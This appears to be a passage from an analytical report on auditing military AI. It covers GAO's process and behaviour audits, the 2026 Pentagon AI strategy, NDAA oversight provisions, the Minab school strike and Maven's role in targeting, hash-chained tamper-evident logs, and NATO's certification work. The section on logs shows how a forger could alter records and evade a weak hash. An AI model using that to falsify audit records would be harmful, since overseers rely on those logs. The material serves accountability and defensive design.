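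Suppose both kinds of auditor visit the navy that flies the ship detector. The process auditor finds a monitoring plan, a named officer and minutes of monthly meetings, and reports no problems. The behaviour auditor takes 200 labels from the March patrols and has someone establish what each vessel was. Of these, 3 of the 140 daytime labels (about 2%) and 12 of the 60 night labels (20%) were wrong. The people at the monthly meetings have only ever seen the overall error rate of 7.5%.

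A system can also work well despite a poor development process. A small team of excellent engineers might build a reliable detector without any committee review. A commander would be lucky to have it, but would have little evidence to show an auditor and nothing to ensure that the next version was as good.

Process audits are popular because they require less access to secret information, cost less, and let a few auditors cover many projects. Their findings also stay relevant for longer. GAO published its report 14 months after its survey closed. By then, test results for a model the department had since replaced would be nearly worthless, but a finding that a project lacked a charter would still apply.

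An audit of behaviour gives more direct evidence, but the auditors need the system itself, independent data and people with clearances who can run the tests. They also need the project to have kept records. If nobody logged the detector's labels in March, the auditors won't have the 200 labels to check. This makes the three "don't know" answers about monitoring more serious, because an outsider may never be able to audit how those systems behaved in service.

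The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes more audits of how models behave. The Pentagon would run its own tests instead of relying on vendors', set safety thresholds for purchases, try to make models fail before deploying them, keep testing them after purchase and store the benchmarks in a shared repository. It would have to withhold some of the test questions from vendors, who could otherwise train their models to pass.

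### The January 2026 strategy and the case for speed

GAO's survey closed almost five months before Secretary Pete Hegseth signed his AI strategy on 9 January 2026, so the strategy did not cause the weaknesses GAO found, but it does affect whether anyone will fix them. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force, and told the department to approach trade-offs about risk as if it were at war.

Hegseth argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, so the side that learns faster will win. He says commercial models improve so quickly that troops with a model that is months old are at a disadvantage, and he describes the new models as more robust as well as smarter. He wants small, accountable teams to give operators tools, gather feedback within days and send out improvements faster than an enemy can adapt. He accepts that this carries risks, but holds that "the risks of not moving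 fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Emil Michael, the under secretary who now oversees CDAO, says that "Speed defines victory in the AI era" (GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). He also argues that the department has historically made too little use of AI (Annett and Giordano, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*). On this view, when a review delays a useful tool by a year, soldiers spend that year with something worse, and reviewers seldom take that harm into account.

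Much of this is persuasive. A new model with few test results can be safer than an old one with many, if the new one really is better. Field use also exposes problems that testers did not anticipate.

However, learning quickly requires finding out when a system was wrong. Someone who uses a chatbot to summarise a report can check the summary against the report, but the crew of a patrol drone may never discover that its system mistook a ferry for a frigate. For systems like this, monitoring produces the feedback that Hegseth wants, so a team that doesn't know whether it will monitor its outputs has a problem by his standards as well as GAO's. The department's 2022 plan also defended responsible AI as a way to go faster, because people hesitate to adopt systems they don't trust.

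The strategy requires CDAO to report monthly on how fast the main projects deploy AI, and to measure how much people use the systems and what effect they have on missions. Future funding will depend mainly on the last two measures. "Mission impact" may include error rates, but Hegseth does not ask for them. He also asks for a benchmark of models' "objectivity". Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that this is much harder to define than the strategy suggests, and asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions (R Street Institute's *Tech leader*).

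Parts of the strategy would help auditors. Each of its seven main projects has a single accountable leader. Components must keep catalogues of their data, and programmes must obtain enough documentation for another company to connect its software without the original contractor's help. Auditors need more documentation than that, although some suppliers would hand over even less without the requirement.

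Hegseth redefined responsible AI and ordered existing guidance to be brought into line with his definition, which makes it harder to know which rules the next auditor should apply. If CDAO rewrites the tenets to match, a project could comply with the new tenets and still have the gaps that GAO found under the old ones. Defense One (2026) read the strategy as treating responsible AI as one of the "blockers" to eliminate. That reading goes a little further than the text, which covers responsible AI and the blockers under separate headings.

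### What Congress has required

Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, which became law in December 2025, requires the assessment framework due in June 2027 and the assessments of major AI systems due by January 2028. The department had until 1 June 2026 to create the team that will write the framework, and has until 1 January 2027 to name the organisations that will lead on particular kinds of AI. Because these requirements are in statute, the department cannot change them on its own, as it could with a memo.

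Only the June 2026 deadline has passed. The department does not appear to have announced the team, but may have created it on time, because Congress required a briefing to the defence committees within 30 days of each step but no public notice. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether the department is obeying the law. Leading the team is a large new task for CDAO, which has struggled to fill its existing oversight posts.

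The framework must combine audits of process and behaviour. For process, it must set requirements for documenting how developers built a model and for "compliance with ethical principles", which the act does not name. For behaviour, it must include performance standards and test procedures, with the level of assessment depending on the risk of the use. It must also include a way to reuse other government agencies' assessments, which could save testers from repeating some work.

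The act exempts systems that are only for research, development or testing and that the department has not deployed for operational use. This makes sense for a laboratory prototype, but it is less clear how the exemption applies to Hegseth's continuous field experiments, in which operators use new tools on real tasks. For example, someone will have to decide whether the ship detector counts as deployed if a navy calls it an experiment for two years while its crews rely on it.

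Section 1061 of the same act requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The notice must describe the weapon and give the reasons for the waiver and its expected length (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*). It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. Congress also added legal reviews to the reports it receives on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

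This makes secret exceptions harder, but the notice can arrive after troops have used the weapon, and Congress gains no power to stop it. This section also requires notice only of waivers, so officials who review a weapon badly and approve it have nothing to report under it. Congress prudently applied the duty to "any successor directive" in case the directive might change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 asked the department to update its guidance on autonomous weapons. According to Mondaq, the memorandum also calls for joint red-team exercises with willing companies and a plan that includes a dedicated test range for national security AI, which would help with audits of behaviour.

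Each intelligence agency must also track the safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness of its AI systems, among other qualities, and the act calls for risk-based testing standards for common uses (Lawfare). Two of the ten components in GAO's survey, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, are intelligence agencies.

#### The fiscal 2027 bill

Several members of Congress want to go further. *S. 4697* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would put design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons into law. In October a bipartisan group of senators proposed new reporting requirements, along with voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Bills like these often fail on their own, so their sponsors try to attach them to the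 annual defence act, which Congress almost always passes.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act on 8 December. The House published a version the same day, and some differences remained to be settled (Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026)). The House text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has sections on a test and evaluation repository, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, and a trial of automated tools for securing data in AI systems.

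Earlier in the year, a House subcommittee's draft proposed a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly (House Armed Services Committee). The two would complement each other, since a military that fields models faster has more need to learn of their failures. The draft has no legal force, so the reporting programme will exist only if Congress keeps it in the final act or the department creates one itself.

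Incident reports would give auditors evidence about system behaviour that GAO's survey could not. If a crew in one fleet reports that the detector labelled a ferry as a frigate, another fleet can check its own logs for the same mistake. The programme's value would depend on what counts as an incident. If crews have to report only accidents that cause injury or damage, nobody will hear about the ferry error, because an operator caught it in time. Aviation authorities collect near-miss reports for this reason, and often protect the people who file them from punishment. A military programme would need similar protection, or crews would have good reason to keep quiet.

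## The Minab school strike and the records an investigation needs

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, during lessons. Most of the dead were children. American forces were using AI to help choose targets, so people soon asked whether software had picked the school. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but does not appear to have published its findings. Outsiders have had to reconstruct events from satellite images, videos, accounts from unnamed officials and a United Nations inquiry.

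### The strike and the official accounts

The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been part of it. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes a satellite image from December 2025 that shows a wall between the two, fresh paint on the school's grounds and people in front of the building. An image from 10.23 on the morning of the strike shows the school and the compound still intact. The missile reportedly hit the school at 10.45. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) puts the number of pupils present at between 170 and 264.

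Counts of the dead range from about 156 to 180. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final figure of 156, which includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports an independent count of 157. Iranian state media said 168, and the Iranian Red Crescent 175. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, a digest of other outlets' stories, gives a figure as high as 180. The accounts also differ on who died. In July, UN Special Rapporteurs (2026) described the victims as "almost all of them women and girls", but the prosecutor's list includes 73 boys and 47 girls.

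American officials have said little on the record. According to ProPublica, President Donald Trump said on 7 March, without evidence, that Iran had carried out the strike, while Secretary Pete Hegseth, standing beside him, said the matter was under investigation. The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. Iran has no Tomahawks. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command (CENTCOM), the American military headquarters for the Middle East, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. In June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose". The administration has still not directly accepted responsibility, although an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had hit the school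 site.

The rest of what the public knows about the American investigation comes from leaks. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times story of 11 March reporting that investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible and traced the strike to outdated targeting data. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a July CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. In October Bloomberg reported that the investigation had been nearly finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold it back until after the elections of 3 November. Investigators reportedly blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and an overreliance on AI. Crust News, which relayed Bloomberg's story, is openly hostile to the administration, but the story also prompted Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to demand the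 findings (*Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay* (2026)).

The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran published its conclusions on 17 September. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime and that the school building was the intended point of impact (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. According to Shalev, the mission had written to Washington three times and received no answer, so it presumably had to judge the targeting process without American records. Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case (*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*).

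### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon, combines satellite images, radar, human intelligence and other data in a single program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that this reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can also suggest targets, help staff rank them and compare ways of attacking them, including the fuel and munitions each would require. It uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. NATO has also bought a version.

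According to senior officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), the Pentagon relied on Maven in the Iran campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven, which had Claude embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and American forces hit more than 3,000 in the first days of the war (The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*). Officers approve the strikes.

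A program that combines data makes the data easier to use, but no more accurate. If an intelligence database lists a building as a naval facility, Maven can put that label on a planner's screen next to this morning's satellite picture, and the label may look as current as the picture.

### How an old entry survived

The official database the military uses to develop targets listed the school building as part of an Iranian naval facility. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. An automated replacement is years behind schedule, and GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies as early as 2020.

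In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, the tool had no link to the target database, and commanders never received the information. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but no one updated its entry. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, so the same failure could easily have happened with other sites.

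The New York Times also reported that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* shows that the school's coloured walls were visible from space by 2018. If both reports are right, the old imagery may already have contained clues that the building was a school, so its age alone would not explain the error. People seem to have trusted the label without looking closely at the picture.

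Several checks could have caught this. When the agency's data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify the target with newer imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times (2026). The newspaper adds that Iran's navy had historically not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which may be why nobody had fixed the entry earlier. Staff can also vet a target, an optional step in which they check the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. CENTCOM reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted this one.

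Albergotti describes a final check 24 to 48 hours before a strike, when reviewers who notice an anomaly can ask for software to compare images of the site over time. Nobody has said publicly whether reviewers asked for this before the Minab strike. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). That charge is more serious than a missed note, because it would mean somebody knew the data might be wrong.

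The account has gaps. The UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to verify it properly (The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). That intelligence sounds recent, whereas the database entry was years old. One person told The Washington Post (2026) that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, and another recalled "some confusion on why it was on the target list". These accounts could all be true if, for example, planners had new intelligence about the compound but an old map of which buildings belonged to it. That is a guess, and the planning records should show whether it is right.

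### Old data or too much speed

Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blame human analysts, who they say missed a school that had its own website and appeared in Iranian business listings. A machine that compared satellite images or searched the internet might well have found it. The compound was a fixed target, probably on a list the military had compiled over decades, while the AI of the time was mainly useful for finding unknown or moving targets. Lawfare similarly blames a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it included AI.

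This account plausibly explains how the entry came to be wrong, but it is weaker evidence of what happened in February, because Albergotti's sources largely describe how the military usually handles such targets. And a target from an old list can still reach a commander through new software that ranks it, summarises its file and sets it beside hundreds of others.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the question of whether AI mistook the school for a military site is too narrow. AI may not have created the bad intelligence, but it can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgements. Some lawmakers share the concern, and a House committee proposed extending the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive to mission planning (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls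 on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*).

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a headquarters has 20 people who each spend eight hours checking targets. That allows 96 minutes of staff time per target for a list of 100, but less than ten minutes for a list of 1,000. If one database entry in 200 is dangerously out of date, the longer list will contain about five bad entries, while the shorter one will typically contain at most one. The reviewers of the longer list therefore have more errors to find and less time to check each target, even though the software has made no mistake of its own.

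Both explanations could be true, since old data could have made the entry false and haste could have kept anyone from catching it. The effect of AI depends on whether commanders use the time it saves to check the same targets more carefully or to strike more of them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, warned Albergotti about relying too much on machine outputs and "short-circuiting critical human review". He also told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career over two decades. A shortage of skilled people would make either explanation more likely.

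Officials have confirmed little about AI's role. According to Particle.news, Cooper said that forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike. The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. No published evidence shows that Maven or Claude suggested the school, ranked it or described it as military, and none rules this out. Bloomberg reported a finding of "overreliance on AI", which, if accurate, could mean several things. Staff may have assumed that anything on the screen had already been checked, or they may have skipped a review because the list was already prioritized. An investigator needs records to determine which happened.

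### What an audit trail must hold

Most of the open questions about Minab correspond to a particular record that an audit trail for the strike should contain.

| Record | What it should contain | What it would answer about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Data version and age | The database entry as it stood that day, the date of each image and the date of the last real check | Did planners use a picture from about 2019, and could they see its date? |
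| Model version | The exact version and settings of Maven and of any language model | Can investigators run the same software again? |
| Output shown | Everything on the planner's screen, including scores and warnings | Did the software suggest the school, or only display an entry from an older list? |
| Alternatives | Other targets, descriptions of the building and courses of action on offer | Did "school" ever appear as a possibility? Could the strike have waited for new images? |
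| Review | Who looked, which files they opened and for how long | Did anyone compare old and new pictures, and did they have seconds or hours? |
| Approval | Who approved the strike, when, and what they had seen | Did that person know the data were old, or that nobody had vetted them? |

The age of data is easy to record badly because an entry has at least three dates: when a satellite took the picture, when an analyst last compared the entry with newer evidence, and when someone last edited the file. If a clerk corrects a spelling in 2025, an entry based on a 2019 picture will look recent to a planner who sees only the edit date. The date of the last comparison matters most, and a staff officer can easily check it against the date of the newest image.

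Knowing the model version is useful mainly for experiments. Investigators could put the original data into the same version of Maven and see whether the school comes up as a target, then repeat the run with the entry corrected. If the school no longer comes up, the software was probably following the database. If it still does, investigators have a second fault to look for. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a rerun cannot replace a saved copy of what the planner saw. The audit trail should also include the question put to the model and the documents it drew on, because a summary alone may not show whether an error came from the source file or from the model.

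Investigators can learn more from a very short review time than from a long one. Nobody can compare several satellite pictures in eight seconds, but a reviewer may have been away from the desk for much of the twenty minutes a file was open. Investigators can also look at a reviewer's decisions over a whole day. If one reviewer approved 300 targets in a shift and rejected none, the review may have been a formality, though a very well-prepared target list could produce the same record.

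The review and approval records also matter for deciding legal responsibility. Human Rights Watch's Washington director said the failure "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". The UN mission went further, finding that the United States had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object. An outsider can show that the school was recognisable, but proving awareness requires evidence of what particular people saw. If the approving officer's screen showed a recent check and no warnings, the case that the officer was reckless is weak, and attention shifts to whoever entered the date. If the officer dismissed a warning on the screen, the case is much stronger. Such a record would help officers who did their jobs properly as much as it would help the victims' families.

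Within a month of the strike, *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) proposed specific questions for the Pentagon's investigation. Such questions are much easier to answer if the military decided beforehand what to save. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* calls for states to document the decisions of operators, commanders and legal advisers in a form that supports independent review, "not just internal record keeping". A military could do this without making the records public, as long as somebody outside the chain of command can read them.

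### Making later changes visible

Whoever controls a log can edit it after an accident. Nobody has publicly shown that anyone altered records about Minab, but readers of the Pentagon's findings will want more than the Pentagon's word that the records are unaltered. Engineers can provide better assurance with a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short number of fixed length, called its hash. The same record always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good function, it is practically impossible to find another record with the same hash.

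In a tamper-evident log, each entry's hash covers the new record and the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

Here H is the hash function, record_i is the record in entry i, and h_i is the hash stored with it. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0. Each hash depends on the one before, so the latest hash depends on every record in the log.

A toy hash function illustrates this. It adds each record to the previous hash, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. The initial hash is zero, and the records below are invented.

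| Entry | Record | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year of the image: 2019 | (0 + 2019) × 37 = 74,703 | 703 |
| 2 | Seconds of review: 40 | (703 + 40) × 37 = 27,491 | 491 |
| 3 | Approving officer's number: 12 | (491 + 12) × 37 = 18,611 | 611 |

That evening the headquarters sends the final hash, 611, to an inspector general. A month later somebody changes the year of the image from 2019 to 2025 to make the data look recent. The first hash should now be 925, but the log still has 703, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice the change. If the person who changed the year also recalculates the whole chain, the hashes become 925, 705 and 529, and someone who had only the log would find nothing wrong with it. The inspector general can still detect the change, because the log now ends in 529 instead of 611.

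The toy function makes it easy to forge a record without changing the final hash. If the culprit also changes the review time from 40 seconds to 818, the second hash is 491 again and the log still ends in 611. The forged log now has a recent picture and a review of nearly fourteen minutes. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible hashes, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find a substitute record that gives the same hash.

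The method depends on someone outside the headquarters holding the latest value. If the only copy of 611 is on the headquarters' own computers, the culprit can replace it too. The headquarters also has to send new values often. If it sends one only at midnight, staff can still rewrite the afternoon's entries that evening, and a campaign with 1,000 targets a day produces many entries. Sending a value every few minutes uses almost no bandwidth, because a SHA-256 hash is only 32 bytes.

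Whoever holds the hash does not need permission to read the log, because the hash of a long secret record reveals practically nothing about the record. A short record is less safe because its contents can be guessed. An outsider who knows that an entry contains only a year could hash every year since 1980 and see which one matches. Engineers prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, and they keep that number with the log. The inspector general could therefore hold a hash for years without learning any secrets, and ask to see the records only if something went wrong.

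A mismatch shows that someone changed the log, but not who changed it or what the original contained. To recover the original, investigators need a backup copy, which they can verify against the saved hashes. If someone destroys every copy, the inspector general can prove that a log existed but cannot recover any of it.

### False entries and missing ones

Suppose the military had kept such a log in February, and its first record wrongly described the school as a naval facility. Years later, an investigator could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the record. The log would then be good evidence of the information planners had, but no evidence that the information was true.

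A log of the strike planning would also have missed the analyst's 2019 warning, because the analyst wrote it in a separate tool. The log would have recorded the false entry without the correction, and an investigator who read only that log might conclude that nobody had ever noticed the school. It would also miss a warning that someone gives by telephone or an objection that an officer raises in a corridor. A strict logging rule might even lead staff to raise more concerns orally, if they expect that anything they write down will be used to blame them.

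Targeting software could block a target from moving forward until someone enters the date of the newest image and states whether the target was vetted. If nobody had requested vetting, the log would say so under a named person's entry. At present, outsiders cannot tell whether CENTCOM skipped vetting or did it and has not disclosed it. A hurried officer could still type "yes", so an auditor would also want to see the vetting team's own log. Two logs kept by different offices are harder to falsify than one, and an auditor could start by asking about any entries that disagree.

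Finding a false entry takes evidence from outside the targeting system. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send conflicts to a person. This would produce false alarms, and an enemy could list a barracks as a kindergarten, so a conflict should prompt a closer look rather than automatically remove the target. A closer look at the Minab site would have been quick because the school had posted photographs of its painted walls online.

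## NATO's review board and its certification standard

NATO bought its own version of Maven eleven months before the Minab strike. By then it had spent two years working on a standard for certifying that AI projects follow its principles of responsible use. Such a certificate could help an ally decide whether to rely on a system it cannot inspect. The standard does not appear to have been published, and it is unclear whether NATO finished it.

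### What the board does

NATO defence ministers agreed on 13 October 2022 to set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, whose first task was the certification standard (NATO, 2022). Each member country nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The early members included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethicists (NATO, 2023).

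In its summary of the board's role, NATO distinguishes the "NATO Enterprise", roughly the alliance's own headquarters, commands and agencies, from the member countries. People who run AI projects within the Enterprise are supposed to assess their work periodically against the principles and comply with the certification standard once the board issues it. Use of the board's toolkits is voluntary for member countries. NATO itself owns few aircraft and weapons, so most of the military AI in the alliance falls under this voluntary arrangement.

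The board also gives allies a forum to exchange good practice. Its listed functions do not include checking the self-assessments or stopping a project. NATO also requires that the board's work not "raise unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. This requirement is reasonable in itself, but a certification standard is useful only if some projects fail it, and the teams whose projects fail will probably consider the standard an unnecessary barrier.

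### The six principles

The principles date from the AI strategy NATO adopted in October 2021. Allies commit to AI that is lawful, reliable, explainable and traceable, with a human clearly responsible for it. It must also be governable, so that people can disengage it if it behaves in unintended ways, and its makers must take steps to minimise unintended bias.

Under the principle of explainability and traceability, AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methodologies, sources and procedures. The principle also requires verification, assessment and validation mechanisms at NATO level, national level or both. The similar American principle of 2020 named an audience, "relevant personnel", and asked for methods that are auditable as well as transparent. NATO's text does not name an audience or use the word "auditable". A country could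 plausibly claim to comply by verifying its ship detector nationally without showing anyone the results.

The reliability principle is more useful to an ally because an allied captain could at least ask what an application's defined use is. The principle requires every application to have "explicit, well-defined use cases". Its owners must test it within those use cases throughout its life, including through established NATO or national certification procedures.

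*NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026), a study based partly on interviews with senior officials, treats principles like these as soft norms through which NATO signals its values to private companies. This may help to explain the wording, since attractive values matter more than pass/fail criteria in persuading a start-up that NATO is an ethical customer.

### What a process certificate is worth

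NATO says its certification standard "will be a process standard", so a certificate would confirm that a team developed its system in an approved way, not that the system performs well. For the ship detector, a process certificate might confirm that the developers controlled versions of their data, tested to a plan and named the person who accepted the risk, whereas a performance certificate might confirm that the detector labels fewer than 1% of civilian vessels as warships in daylight and calm water.

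Starting with process makes sense because NATO was piloting AI for cyber defence, climate change and imagery analysis when it set up the board, and no single performance test could cover all three. Like the findings of a process audit, a process certificate also stays relevant for longer and reveals fewer secrets. It could cover a team that releases a new model every month, if the approved process includes retesting.

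Suppose the captain of a Danish frigate is about to act on reports from a Dutch drone whose detector has a process certificate. The captain can infer that somebody defined the detector's purpose and tested it, and that investigators will probably find records if something goes wrong. But the certificate doesn't show how often the detector mistakes a ferry for a warship, whether anyone tested it in the Baltic in winter, or whether the testers ran 25 trials or 3,000.

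The certificate is still some evidence of performance, because careful teams tend to build better systems. In an invented example, careful teams built 70 of 100 allied ship detectors, and 56 of those 70 meet the Danish navy's limit on errors. Careless teams built the other 30, of which 12 meet the limit. A captain who knows nothing about a detector's makers has a 68% chance of getting one that meets the limit. If only the careful teams have certificates, choosing a certified detector raises that chance to 80%.

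Now suppose that teams certify themselves, and that half of the careless teams do so along with the careful ones. Of the 85 certified detectors, 62 are good, or about 73%. If every team certifies itself, the figure returns to 68% and the certificate is useless to the captain.

A certificate's value depends largely on who awards it. According to *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), people can rely on a certificate because of the independent experts who examined the system, the reputation of the accredited organisation and the criteria they applied. NATO's self-assessments provide criteria but no independent experts. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) adds that certification is usually complex, costly and slow, and that people can forge certificates. Forgery is probably a minor worry between allied navies, which can check certificates with each other directly. Staffing is a bigger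 worry, since a small ally may have only a handful of people able to do the work.

### The missing standard

The board began work on the standard at its meeting of 7 February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year. In May 2024, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, by a NATO adviser (Nguyen, 2024), listed the alliance's main policy milestones up to that year. The list includes the board's creation but no certification standard.

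Two months later, NATO published a revised AI strategy that called for "a growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes" and other tools. It also said that NATO needed to understand better which testers and certification bodies existed, so that it could develop a baseline recommendation of best practices in certification. This suggests that the alliance did not yet have a finished standard in use.

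The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), updated on 30 November 2026, lists the start of work on the standard but not its completion. It also lists the opening of a regional office in London, so NATO probably did not omit the completion for lack of space. NATO may have issued the standard internally, or the board may still be working on it.

In late 2024 Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, said that his team had worked with NATO to develop a version of its toolkit that matched the alliance's principles. He said the NATO version is not public, whereas anyone can read the American original, an interactive checklist, online (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*).

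NATO had said the standard would help industry as well as institutions, and a company cannot design a product to meet a standard it cannot read. Secrecy is also harder to justify for a procedure than for test results.

Meanwhile, NATO has put more visible effort into testing products. Under its Rapid Adoption Action Plan of June 2025, it aims to get new technology into allied forces within 24 months, partly through "NATO standards of approval that build trust". In March 2026 a NATO range in Latvia began its first testing campaign for uncrewed systems. NATO also plans a marketplace for counter-drone equipment that it has tested. These efforts could eventually give allies the performance evidence that a process certificate lacks, but NATO's page does not include pass marks or results.

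### The European Defence Agency's ten steps

The European Defence Agency, a European Union body to which neither the United States nor Britain belongs, has published a much more detailed process. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), by the agency's working group, criticises developers for building models in isolation and testing them on a few curated datasets, without considering the larger system or its users. It proposes ten levels, numbered 0 to 9, that run from first principles, through research, prototypes and integration, to monitoring. Each level ends with a review and tests, after which the reviewers decide how the project should continue.

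At Level 0, a team developing the ship detector would need only an idea and some mathematics, which the head of the laboratory would normally review. At Level 1, it would run small experiments on sample or synthetic images. Messy code is acceptable, but the team must already give version numbers to its code, models and data, because gaps in these records are hard to fix later. At Level 2, it would try the detector in simulation and write formal requirements with a way to verify each one. The team must make its analyses reproducible before moving on.

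At Level 3 the team builds a sound prototype, and engineers review the code, documentation and version control. The team also has to reduce the many possible situations at sea to a manageable set of test scenarios. The working group suggests finding the factors that make a situation critical, gathering evidence on why they do, and then grouping situations by cause. For example, if fog and low sun both cause errors by hiding a ship's outline, testers might be able to group them. That would help justify treating the two conditions as equivalent in the assurance case, but the grouping could hide a dangerous condition if the team has the cause wrong.

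The levels would give the Danish captain more information than a pass-or-fail certificate. If the Dutch detector had passed only Level 2, the captain would know that its results might come entirely from simulated data. But the agency presents the process as an example, so no government has to follow it. The early reviews also depend heavily on the research team itself, though military reviewers take part. That seems fine for an early idea, but an ally would want to know how independent the later reviewers were.

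### How NATO checked Maven

NATO's purchase of Maven is the best public test of how it assures a major AI system in practice. Its communications agency finalised the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out the requirement, making it one of the fastest procurements in the alliance's history (NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025)). Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reports that NATO did not disclose the price.

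NATO chose Palantir's Maven without a competition between suppliers. Rozouvan (2025) reported in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that a representative of SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Belgium, justified the choice by describing Maven as "active and proven" in nine member nations. Use in the field provides some evidence, especially that software does not crash, but it is weaker evidence about a new installation with different data and users. NATO planned to demonstrate Maven at its interoperability exercise that spring but not to test it officially alongside other systems, for what an official called technical reasons.

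The system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026. The communications agency confirmed that it met all the military command's requirements, and a separate board accredited it for NATO's classified network (Joint Warfare Centre, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, 2026). Colonel Arnel David, the American officer in charge of the project, also said that it complied with NATO standards 4774 and 4778 (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, 2026).

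Those two standards cover confidentiality labels and how software attaches them to data. If an ally supplies an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, staff can tag the image so that it never appears in the targeting part of the program (AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*). This is more reliable than depending on officers to remember the condition.

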